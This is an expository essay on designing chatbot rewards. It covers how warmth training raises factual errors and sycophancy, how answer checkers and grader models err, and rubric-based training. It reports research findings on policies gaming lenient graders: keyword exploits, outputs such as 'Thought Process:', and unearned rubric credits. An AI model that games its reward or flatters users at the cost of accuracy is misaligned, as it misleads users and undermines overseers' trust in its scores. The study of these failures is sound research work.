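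The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between users and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. GPT-4o rewrote each reply in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve its exact meaning and factual accuracy. The researchers compared 50 of the rewrites with the originals. They then fine-tuned five models on the warm replies: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. This kind of fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce example texts, without anyone scoring the model's own answers.

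To check that the models had become warmer, the researchers compared how likely a text is after openings like "My friend said" with how likely it is after openings like "The stranger said". Human raters also found the fine-tuned models warmer. Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then leveled off, so the researchers compared each original model with its version after two passes.

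The test questions came from four collections with checkable answers:

- TriviaQA, on general knowledge (500 questions)
- TruthfulQA, on common misconceptions (500)
- MedQA, on medicine, reworded so that a user asks about a relative (500)
- Disinfo, on conspiracy theories and other disinformation (125)

The models answered in free text. GPT-4o marked the answers, and human annotators checked a sample. The original models were wrong on 4% to 35% of the questions, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. In a statistical analysis that controlled for differences between tasks and models, warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points.

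In a summary of its researchers' study, the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives the example of a user asking whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call the idea a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response" and add that it can sometimes bring relief.

Ibrahim and colleagues then added a sentence to each question to show how the user felt, how the user saw the model, or how much was at stake. In some versions the user also stated a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

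| What the message contained | Extra errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| The question and any emotion | 8.87 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and high or low stakes | 7.42 |
| The question and a remark on the user's relationship with the model | 6.55 |
| The question and deference toward the model | 5.24 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

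Sadness widened the gap by 60%, while anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference. Sycophancy accounts for roughly 4 of the 11 points for false beliefs, because warm models already made about 7 more errors per hundred questions when nobody had suggested a wrong answer.

The choice of baseline affects how large these results sound. In an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) compared the 11.9 points for sadness with a baseline of 6.8 and wrote that the gap had nearly doubled. The *Nature* version uses 7.43 for that comparison but keeps 6.8 as the baseline for the 12.1 points. The 6.8 figure matches the plain average of the four tasks, and the 7.43 figure comes from the statistical model.

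### How 7 points became "10 to 30"

The abstract of the *Nature* article gives the increase in errors as 10 to 30 percentage points. None of the four task averages reaches 10, and Ibrahim and colleagues do not show how they got the range. It most likely describes individual models on particular tasks or kinds of message, because the models differed considerably. One chart shows the results for three of them, averaged over the tasks for each kind of message. Its scale ends at a drop of about 6 points for GPT-4o, 10 for Llama-70b and 25 for Qwen-32b. For a designer who wants to know the typical effect, 7.43 is the better figure, and 30 is best treated as close to the worst case.

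Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) overstate the number further in the press release, where they write that warmth training makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate." A percentage change is different from a change in percentage points. If a model's error rate rises from 20% to 30%, the increase is 10 percentage points. The model makes 50% more errors, but its accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, which is a loss of 12.5%.

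### Length, cold rewrites and other controls

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to the style of the training text, so Ibrahim and colleagues gave the models three standard tests. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, which covers broad knowledge, and GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates on AdvBench, so a developer who ran only these three tests would have noticed almost nothing wrong.

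Length was another possible cause of the warm models' extra errors, since their answers averaged 734 characters and the originals' 877. Each additional 100 characters was associated with 0.32 points fewer errors, so the 143-character difference should account for a little under half a point. Adjusting for length reduced the effect of warmth from 7.43 points to 6.99.

For the most informative control, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below, depending on the condition. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of them. If fine-tuning on these conversations were harmful in itself, it should have harmed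 the cold models too.

The researchers also told three of the original models to be warm, without fine-tuning them. Accuracy fell again, though by less and not as consistently. The largest drops, up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b, came when the user stated a false belief.

The models imitated rewritten text, so the experiment does not show what happens when a policy produces its own answers and is rewarded for warm ones. The warm and cold replies may also differ in more than warmth, as Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge. For instance, a concise reply has less room for a hedge that blurs the answer. The researchers had to use a lower learning rate for the cold version of GPT-4o because its training was unstable, so the two versions were not trained identically. They also excluded answers in which a model said it could not answer, except on Disinfo, where they counted refusals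 as correct. If warmth training turned some "I am not sure" replies into friendly guesses, or the reverse, the error rates would not fully reflect the change.

### A reply with a neutral control

The cold replies were rewritten too. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the missing comparison is a model trained on the same conversations with the original replies. In October 2026 they published such a comparison for three models of about 8 billion parameters each, using a rebuilt training set of 15,870 conversations, nearly ten times the previous size. Their eleven tests draw on all four question collections that Ibrahim and colleagues used. They score MASK, the source of the Disinfo questions, for honesty rather than correctness, so the table gives the percentage of correct answers on the other three.

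| Model and test | Before fine-tuning | Unchanged replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 74 | 65 | 65 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 66 | 64 | 60 |
| Llama, MedQA | 59 | 57 | 56 |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 82 | 73 | 76 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 54 | 49 | 45 |
| Qwen, MedQA | 66 | 63 | 62 |
| DeepSeek, TruthfulQA | 73 | 70 | 71 |
| DeepSeek, TriviaQA | 49 | 35 | 44 |
| DeepSeek, MedQA | 68 | 58 | 59 |

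The models lost an average of 6.3 points across the nine rows after training on unchanged replies and 5.9 after training on warm ones. The second loss is close to what Ibrahim and colleagues found, but here warmth caused no additional loss. Shi and colleagues blame the losses on a mismatch between the multi-turn training conversations and tests that ask one factual question at a time.

This is a serious objection, but it does not explain why the cold models, which learned from the same kind of conversations, lost little or nothing. One reason may be that they were much larger than the models of Shi and colleagues. Ibrahim and colleagues suspected from the MMLU result that small models are more easily damaged. The amount of training data and the format of the tests also differed. On TruthfulQA, for example, the models of Shi and colleagues picked one of two given answers, while those in the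 earlier study wrote their own.

The neutral comparison also provides little evidence about sycophancy, where the earlier study found some of its largest effects. On the sycophancy test that Shi and colleagues used, the original Llama resisted the user's view only 3.7% of the time, so it had hardly any room to get worse. The other two models did little better.

Other results in the same paper suggest that warmth does do some harm by itself. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned the three models on 4,803 examples drawn from the same kinds of tasks as the tests. One version of each model was warm throughout, while the other varied its tone, with direct answers for mathematics, firm ones for users with mistaken opinions, professional ones for medicine and warm ones for emotional support. The uniformly warm versions kept almost all their accuracy on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA. But on MASK, a test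 of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, they lost 23, 9 and 13 points, while the versions with varied tone lost 8, gained 20 and lost 6. MASK has only 125 questions, so a difference of a few points could be chance, but the warm version scored lower than the varied one in all three models. This experiment had no neutral version, so it can't show how much of the gap came from harm done by uniform warmth and how much from benefits of the varied training, such as practice in firm disagreement.

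Shi and colleagues also ran the only experiment here that trained directly on a style reward. They rewarded one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mainly for empathy, with smaller terms for length and response quality. Its empathy rose, but its factual recall and its honesty on MASK fell, and it became slightly more sycophantic. They call the result preliminary because it comes from a single run, but the experiment is closer to the designer's situation than any of the imitation experiments.

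### A necessary trade-off or an inherited habit

Nothing about the meaning of a warm reply requires it to be wrong. A chatbot can tell someone who believes 91 is prime, "Lots of people think so, but it's 7 times 13." The test material in *FIGS* (2026), which concerns the measurement of sycophancy, applies this idea systematically. It contains 50 pairs of replies to people asking for advice. Both replies in a pair open with the same warm sentence and continue with the same reasoning, and only the conclusion differs:

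reply A = opening + reasoning + the conclusion the facts support
reply B = opening + reasoning + agreement with the user

One pair of replies answers a user who won't let the grandparents hold a newborn because they refused flu shots, but who gives priority to relatives who tried to get vaccinated. Reply A calls the worry reasonable and then advises one rule for everyone. This shows that a reply can be warm and still reach a sound conclusion, and a policy can in principle learn to produce such replies.

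A chatbot that has to correct someone may still seem a little less warm. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated replies that ranged from critical to extremely flattering, and they found the critical ones least warm. Among the other replies, more agreement did not keep making a reply seem warmer, so flattery would usually add nothing. The exception was when the user described a conflict in a personal relationship.

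The rival explanation is that models learned the association from people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two routes. Warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversation, and the people who rate chatbots' answers may favor pleasant ones over correct ones. In the opening example, this would mean that the policy's polite answers are already wrong more often than its blunt ones, so training it to be polite makes it wrong more often. This explanation fits the findings that the gap was widest when a user was sad or mistaken, which is when a kind person is most tempted to agree, and that it nearly vanished on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

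Ibrahim and colleagues also found the effect in five models of very different sizes, and with instructions as well as fine-tuning. They take this as a sign that the trade-off is real and not an accident of method. The results are good evidence that the effect is widespread, but they don't show that it is necessary, because all five models learned from human text and we would expect them to share its habits.

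There is some evidence that losing accuracy when warm is a habit that can be changed. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, different instructions about tone. An instruction to be warm everywhere cut its TriviaQA score from 73.2% to 62.0%. An instruction to be warm about feelings and direct about facts gave the best TriviaQA score of all those tested, and lowered its school mathematics score by at most 1.1 points. On Llama-8b, the instruction to be warm everywhere halved the medical reasoning score but raised the mathematics score from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because the long instruction also prompted the model to reason more carefully. An unavoidable effect of warmth would be unlikely to vary this much. Sycophancy was harder to reduce. Even under the best instruction, GPT-4o-mini sided with the user 89% of the time.

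The habit explanation is better supported, but designers still can't treat style and correctness as independent. In existing models, rewarding one can change the other, by an amount that depends on the model, the question and the user's mood. A clearer test would train large models on four versions of the same replies: unchanged, warm, cold, and warm but plainly correcting the user. It would then compare how the models respond to users who are sad or mistaken. If the model trained on the fourth version was as accurate as the one trained on unchanged replies and as warm as the one trained on ordinary warm replies, the case for a necessary trade-off would be weak.

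## Turning correctness and style into scores

Training a chatbot on correctness can change its style, and the reverse, so a designer who cares about both has to score both. Many questions have a known answer, so correctness may be easier to score than style. But a program or a model still has to decide whether a reply contains that answer, and the two make different kinds of mistakes.

### Matching a known answer

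The cheapest method is a program that extracts the final answer from a reply, tidies it and compares it with an answer key. For the question about 91, the crudest version searches for the letters "no". It passes both correct replies and fails "Great question! Yes, it is" and "Yes, obviously." It also passes "I am not sure," because "not" starts with those letters. Searching for "no" as a whole word fixes that, but the program still rejects "It isn't, because 7 times 13 is 91" and accepts "No doubt about it, 91 is prime."

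Rejecting a correct answer is a false negative, and accepting a wrong one is a false positive. Answer-matching programs mostly produce false negatives. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a probability problem whose answer key is 448/15625. The model answered 0.028672, which is the same number, and the program marked it wrong. On a set of 500 problems, the program wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that such programs miss 14% of correct answers on average. *TinyV* (2025) traces these errors mainly to ordinary words in the reply or the key, which is a problem for a chatbot that answers in sentences.

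Some checker errors have trivial causes. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 answers without changing their meaning and tested them on four widely used checkers. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. In the default setting of one popular checker, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. It could accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a period. Another checker allowed an error of 0.01% of the correct value, so it accepted answers that were off by one when the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

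Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of these errors and their effect on training. If a checker accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ₊ and rejects a correct one with probability ρ₋, the average scores of correct and wrong answers differ by

J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋.

A checker that rejects 14% of correct answers and accepts 1% of wrong ones has a J of 0.85, compared with 1 for a perfect checker. If the errors are random, the lower J mostly slows learning. Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous, because the policy can learn the pattern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this with deliberately faulty checkers. One gave credit to any reply containing a certain keyword. Gupta and Joshi report that with "python" as the keyword, accuracy on arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with an accurate checker. Another checker rejected everything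 in English, and the policy learned to answer in Chinese. A policy trained on questions like the one about 91 could similarly learn to answer "Yes and no", which passes every time if the checker looks for the right word anywhere in the reply.

### Right answers for wrong reasons

A checker will pass a right answer with a false reason, such as "No, because 91 is even," more often when there are fewer possible answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models rarely reached the right answer to a mathematics problem by invalid reasoning, since bad reasoning seldom produces the one right number. But when models had to pick the better of two replies and explain the choice, they often picked correctly and explained badly. "Is 91 prime?" also has only two possible answers, so a guess will often be right.

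The designer can make guessing harder by asking for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 91, rather than asking whether 91 is prime. A program can check the answer by multiplying the numbers, though few explanations are this easy to verify. The chatbot can't pass by choosing between "yes" and "no", and an answer like "No, because 91 is even" fails.

### Running tests

When the chatbot writes code, the designer can run it. Tests check only the program's behavior, so an unexpected form does less harm than in answer matching, but wrong programs can easily pass. Suppose a user asks for a program that recognizes primes, and the tests cover the numbers from 2 to 40. A program that checks only whether 2, 3 or 5 divides a larger number passes every test, but it wrongly reports that 49 and 91 are prime.

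Gupta and Joshi cite a study that expanded HumanEval, a standard collection of programming problems, to 80 times as many tests. Measured success rates fell by as much as 28.9%. But more tests help only if they are correct. In another study they cite, language models wrote additional tests to cover what existing ones missed, and 61.9% of those tests were defective, rejecting a solution known to be correct.

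### Asking a model to grade

Many questions have neither an answer key nor a test. For these, a designer can give a language model the question, the reply and perhaps a rubric, and ask whether the reply is right. A grader model can also help when there is an answer key, since it may recognize that 0.028672 and 448/15625 are equal.

Grader models tend to be lenient. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* found that a grader model wrongly accepted 168 answers and wrongly rejected 81 on the same 500 problems where the matching program made 52 errors. One accepted reply should have computed 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... − 100, which is −50, but it copied out a different sum and ended with empty answer boxes. Some graders even approve a reply that consists of a single colon. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy that learned to exploit a similar weakness, and by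 the end 94% of its outputs were the words "Thought Process:".

Graders make subtler errors on longer arguments. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that its own grader gave too much credit to polished proofs with a false central claim, and treated fatal gaps as minor omissions. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a grader that awarded credit item by item to a proof whose basic definition was wrong, even though the mistake made the later steps meaningless. Grading this way would give "No, because 91 is even" one point for the verdict and another for offering a reason.

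### Splitting politeness into yes-or-no statements

Style has no answer key. If a designer asks graders to rate politeness from 1 to 10, each grader has to decide what politeness is, and they may decide differently. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, cite evidence that graders become more reliable when a broad quality is broken into yes-or-no items. OpenAI's rule-based rewards, for example, build on short plain-language rules. Yes-or-no items are easy to add up and audit, but they are coarse.

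The table applies two possible style items to the five replies about 91, alongside two items for correctness.

| Reply | Says 91 is not prime | Gives its factors | Contains a friendly phrase | Avoids suggesting the answer is obvious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No, it isn't. 91 is 7 times 13." | yes | yes | no | yes |
| "No, 7 times 13, as anyone could check." | yes | yes | no | no |
| "Great question! Yes, it is." | no | no | yes | yes |
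| "Yes, obviously." | no | no | no | no |
| "I am not sure" | no | no | no | yes |

The only reply that passes the friendly-phrase item is a wrong one, even though the item looks like a reasonable test of politeness. The polite and rude correct replies both fail it. The last item separates them, because the first reply is polite mostly in that it contains nothing rude. That item still can't distinguish courtesy from neutrality, and it catches only one kind of rudeness, so "Seriously? 7 times 13" might well pass.

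Splitting politeness into separate rubric items loses some of what people mean by it. "Great question!" sounds friendly the first time, but probably sarcastic when a user asks the same thing for the fourth time, and a grader can tell the difference only by reading the whole conversation. A user may also want bluntness. If someone writes "Just yes or no, please," the best reply is "No," which fails the friendly-phrase item. The designer can write a separate rubric for each question or add an item such as "uses the tone the user asked for," but that item leaves part of the judgment to the grader again.

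Politeness also varies between languages and cultures. Shan and Shao point to the honorific forms of Japanese and Korean, which depend on who is speaking to whom. A rule about friendly phrases doesn't cover the choice of form. Grader models aren't a reliable alternative. One study they cite found that grader models' verdicts were only weakly consistent across languages, with an agreement of about 0.3 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Shan and Shao propose keeping criteria such as factual accuracy the same everywhere and writing those for formality separately for each language. Another option is to leave tone out of the rubric, as in Step-Audio-R1.5, a speech system they describe. It uses a rubric for content and consistency but learns tone and naturalness from comparisons between replies.

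### What training does to a lenient grader

A designer might accept some grading errors if they stayed rare. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested whether such errors do stay rare. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer open-ended medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own rubric, which a grader model applied. In each field they ran the training twice with the same settings, once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger and more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B.

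Every 25 training steps, a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the policy's answers to 300 test questions against the same rubrics. The panel had no influence on training. Mahmoud and colleagues then looked only at new credits, meaning criteria that the training grader marked as met but had marked as unmet 25 steps earlier. They computed

exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all new credits).

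If the policy gains ten equally weighted credits and the whole panel rejects four, the rate is 40%.

| Training grader | Field | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | stayed at 15–21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | stayed at 19–28% |

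The weak grader agreed with the panel on more than four in five medical verdicts before training, but by the end of training the panel rejected about two in three of its new credits. Both figures can hold because training favors answers that the grader overrates, so new credits are not a random sample of verdicts. As the policy runs out of easy real improvements, more of the remaining gains come from the grader's mistakes. Larger policies did not help. At 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

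The panel can be wrong too. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with human experts, the strong training grader matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of the credits it gave and the panel rejected may have been deserved. The case against the weak grader is firmer because it is also supported by a separate test, HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277. The one trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

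A designer who can't afford a panel can use a cheaper warning sign that training should stop. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how probable those answers were under the same policy without the rubric. The difference between the answers' probabilities with and without the rubric shrinks as the policy learns what the rubric requires. In all four runs, this measure was at its best within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The weak grader's score gave no such warning, because it kept rising until the end of training or close to it.

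### Three kinds of grader error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 credits that the panel had unanimously rejected and used language models to describe and sort the causes. Three kinds of error were about equally common:

- **Accepting part of a criterion (36.0%).** The criterion asks for three items, each with an explanation, and the grader accepts a list without the explanations.
- **Treating something implied as stated (34.6%).** The reply makes a recommendation without the required reason, and the grader gives credit anyway.
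- **Matching too loosely (29.4%).** The reply mentions a related idea, or only the general topic, and the grader accepts it as the exact claim.

If the criterion is "says that 91 is not prime and gives its factors," a grader making the first error would credit "No, it isn't." A grader making the second would credit "Try dividing it by 7," which only hints that 91 is not prime. One making the third might even credit "A prime has exactly two divisors."

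The weak grader gave about seven times as many bad credits as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Both graders were already told that every part of a criterion had to be met, so repeating the rule is unlikely to be enough. Splitting the criterion about 91 in two, as in the earlier table, at least prevents the first error.

### A good grader with a poor list

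The second finding concerns the rubric itself. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong grader and compared its answers with those of the untrained model. Judges who had the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions. The same three frontier models, judging without the rubric, preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated both models from 1 to 7:

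| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The judges without the rubric were still told to count false claims and to rate a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. These instructions surely shifted the overall ratings toward the untrained model, though many designers would give the same ones. Using the strong grader instead of the weak one reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But even in the best of the four runs, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons judged without the rubric.

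A likely reason is that the rubrics gave little weight to avoiding errors and unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria from 500 questions. Presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something such as a particular fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence criteria, which penalize errors and unwanted content (for example, "does not fabricate any eligibility criteria"), carried 8.6%. The remainder fitted neither group. Over the training run, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The clearest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

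Meanwhile, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer and contain more false claims, but the proportion of their claims that were false barely differed. The policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it wrote more. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether a more balanced rubric would have prevented the decline.

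A rubric from the same collection, printed in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), shows how easily this happens. It is for a question about the probability of rolling a number on a die that is neither odd nor a multiple of 5. The answer is 1/2. The rubric has 16 criteria, including one for at least four numbered sections with descriptive headings, one for mathematical typesetting, and one for being concise. Under a similar rubric for whether 91 is prime, "No, it isn't. 91 is 7 times 13" would score lower than a short essay.

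### Why faults are harder to list than merits

A rubric writer can usually start from a good answer and list what it contains. If the question is whether 91 is prime, the list is a verdict and two factors. The writer has no comparable source for a list of faults. A wrong answer might claim that 91 is even, that it is 9 times 11, or that mathematicians disagree. Many faults also appear only after training has changed the policy, when the rubric is already finished.

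Faults are often harder to grade as well. A grader can confirm that an answer mentions 7 times 13 by finding one passage, but to confirm that the answer contains no false statement, the grader has to check every sentence and know whether it is true. A lenient grader, which gives credit when in doubt, would overlook some of the faults.

A rubric should count rudeness as a fault. Penalizing listed phrases such as "obviously" and "as anyone could check" will make them rarer, but it won't affect "I'll explain it slowly, then." Friendly phrases are also easy to list and detect, but if the rubric rewards them, a policy can add "Great question!" to an insult and still earn points. A broad item such as "does not belittle the user" covers more cases, but it depends on the grader to recognize belittling, which is the kind of judgment that the yes-or-no items were meant to replace. A sensible rubric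 would probably use the broad item with a few specific examples and leave out friendly phrases.

### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues propose a way to limit the damage without rewriting the rubric. At each training step, their method randomly removes some of the criteria, keeps at least three, and computes the usual weighted score from the rest. It uses the same remaining criteria for all answers to the same question so that their scores are comparable. This is meant to keep a trick that satisfies only one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, from raising the score at every step. An answer that is better in many ways keeps most of its lead whichever criteria remain.

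They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and scientific rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to score answers to new questions. Without dropout, the largest model's medical score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini for the same answers kept rising to 72%. The table gives the average scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6 late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

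| Field and model size | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout never made the late score worse in these runs, but in a further medical run, dropping 60% of the criteria made it worse. The best scores during training were about the same with and without dropout, so the benefit is a slower decline. With half the criteria dropped, the largest model's science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout.

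The medical gains are less certain than they look, because Yang and colleagues trained only once in every setting but one. They trained the medical model with 4 billion parameters twice with half the criteria dropped, and it scored 26.2 the first time and 23.1 the second, which is no better than the 23.2 it scored without dropout. Chance differences between runs can therefore be as large as any of the medical gains. The largest model's science gains, 6.4 and 7.0 points, are harder to attribute to chance.

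Criteria that repeat each other weaken the method. The rubric for the die has three items about calculating the probability, so dropping one leaves two others that reward nearly the same thing. If two duplicate criteria each have a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which they call Block Dropout. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six combinations of field and size. However, the largest gain comes from a comparison with the weaker of the two repeated runs, and the earlier pair of runs favored ordinary dropout by 1.1 points.

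Dropout can only remove criteria, so it can't penalize a fault that nobody listed. It could also make the penalties for the few listed faults noisier. If a chatbot's rubric has one item against rudeness, dropping half the criteria leaves about half the training steps with no penalty for an insult. The item counts for more when it is present, so the average pressure on the policy stays roughly the same. Yang and colleagues mention exempting some criteria from dropout, though they did not test it. An item against rudeness would be a natural candidate.

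## Deciding how large each penalty should be

Exempting the rudeness item from dropout means its penalty applies at every training step, but the designer still has to decide how many points to subtract for an insult. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and rudeness subtracts r points. At r = 0.3, the polite correct answer about 91 scores 1, the rude correct answer 0.7, the polite wrong answer 0 and the rude wrong answer −0.3. Most designers would accept that order, and it stays the same for any r between 0 and 1. If r is above 1, the polite wrong answer, "Great question! Yes, it is", scores higher than the rude correct answer, as it did with the courtesy bonus of 1.2.

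### The price of politeness in accuracy

A designer who keeps r below 1 can still lose a lot of accuracy, because training changes the policy's habits across many questions at once. Take a policy that is always rude and answers a fraction a of its questions correctly. Its average reward is a − r. If becoming polite costs it a fraction d of its accuracy, its average reward becomes a − d. Politeness therefore pays whenever

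r > d.

The warm models of Ibrahim and colleagues made about 7 more errors per hundred questions than the originals. If being polite lowered a policy's accuracy by the same amount, r = 0.08 would be enough for politeness to raise its total reward. Setting r = 0.3, which looks harmless, would offset a loss of up to 30 percentage points.

Few chatbots are rude in every reply, and one that is rude in a share u of its replies gains only r × u by becoming polite. At r = 0.3, a chatbot that is rude in one reply out of five gains 0.06, which is less than a loss of 7 points (0.07). The gain would exceed that loss only if r were above 0.35.

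So r sets how much accuracy the reward trades for politeness. At 0.3, replacing ten rude replies with polite ones makes up for three extra wrong answers. If the policy can be polite without losing accuracy, even a tiny r makes the polite correct answer score highest. This is a good argument for a small r, which favors politeness when it doesn't reduce accuracy and favors accuracy when the two conflict. In practice, though, a tiny difference in score gives training little signal.

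### A penalty for wrong answers

So far a wrong answer and a polite "I am not sure" both score 0, so the policy has nothing to lose by guessing. Suppose that a wrong answer now costs k points and "I am not sure" still scores 0. A policy that has a probability q of being right expects to earn

q − k(1 − q)

by answering politely. This is above 0 only if

q > k/(1 + k).

With the penalty, turning a right answer into a wrong one lowers the reward by 1 + k points instead of 1. For a policy that answers everything, politeness therefore raises the reward only if d is less than r/(1 + k).

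| Penalty k | Confidence above which answering pays | Largest accuracy loss that r = 0.3 pays for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 points |
| 1 | 0.5 | 15 points |
| 3 | 0.75 | 7.5 points |
| 9 | 0.9 | 3 points |

A designer who has settled on r and later raises k has therefore made courtesy count for less, perhaps without meaning to.

The penalty k needed to stop blind guessing depends on the question. "Is 91 prime?" has two possible answers, so a coin toss is right half the time and k must exceed 1. A random guess at someone's birthday is right one time in 365, so k only has to exceed 1/364.

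Together, the two penalties can also discourage a policy from giving answers that are probably right. If a policy has only learned to answer rudely, its expected reward for answering is q − k(1 − q) − r. This is higher than the reward for a polite "I am not sure" only if q is above (k + r)/(1 + k). With k = 1 and r = 0.3, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.65. Until the policy learns to answer politely, the rudeness penalty trains it to withhold answers that it would get right 60% of the time.

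### Telling the model what a mistake costs

Exams have long used this arithmetic. India's JEE, an entrance exam, and earlier versions of the American SAT are among those that have taken off points for wrong answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose doing the same in tests of language models, and telling the model the rule. Each question would come with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake costs t/(1 − t). This is the threshold formula turned around, so t = 0.75 corresponds to a penalty of 3. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its own formula gives 3.)

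They are concerned more with tests than with training rewards. They argue that models go on making confident false claims partly because developers compete on tests that give no credit for admitting doubt. Under right-or-wrong scoring, some guess always has a higher expected score than "I don't know", whatever the model believes. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

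*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version published in *Nature*, shows that the choice of k can change which version of a model scores higher. The researchers put 4,326 factual questions to four models. The scores imply that GPT-5 answered 49% of them correctly and 44% wrongly. When the researchers had it answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed, correct answers fell to 42% and wrong ones to 14%. With no penalty for mistakes (k = 0), this cautious version scores lower than the original. At k = 1 it scores higher, 0.28 compared with 0.05. The two break even at k = 0.07/0.30, or about 0.23, so the cautious version is better if a wrong answer does at least a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good.

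Stating the penalty in the question helped too, but it helped some models more than others. With k = 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, but Gemini 3 Pro's only from 0.43 to 0.46. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than they would have scored by replying "I don't know" to every question.

### Replies to the proposal

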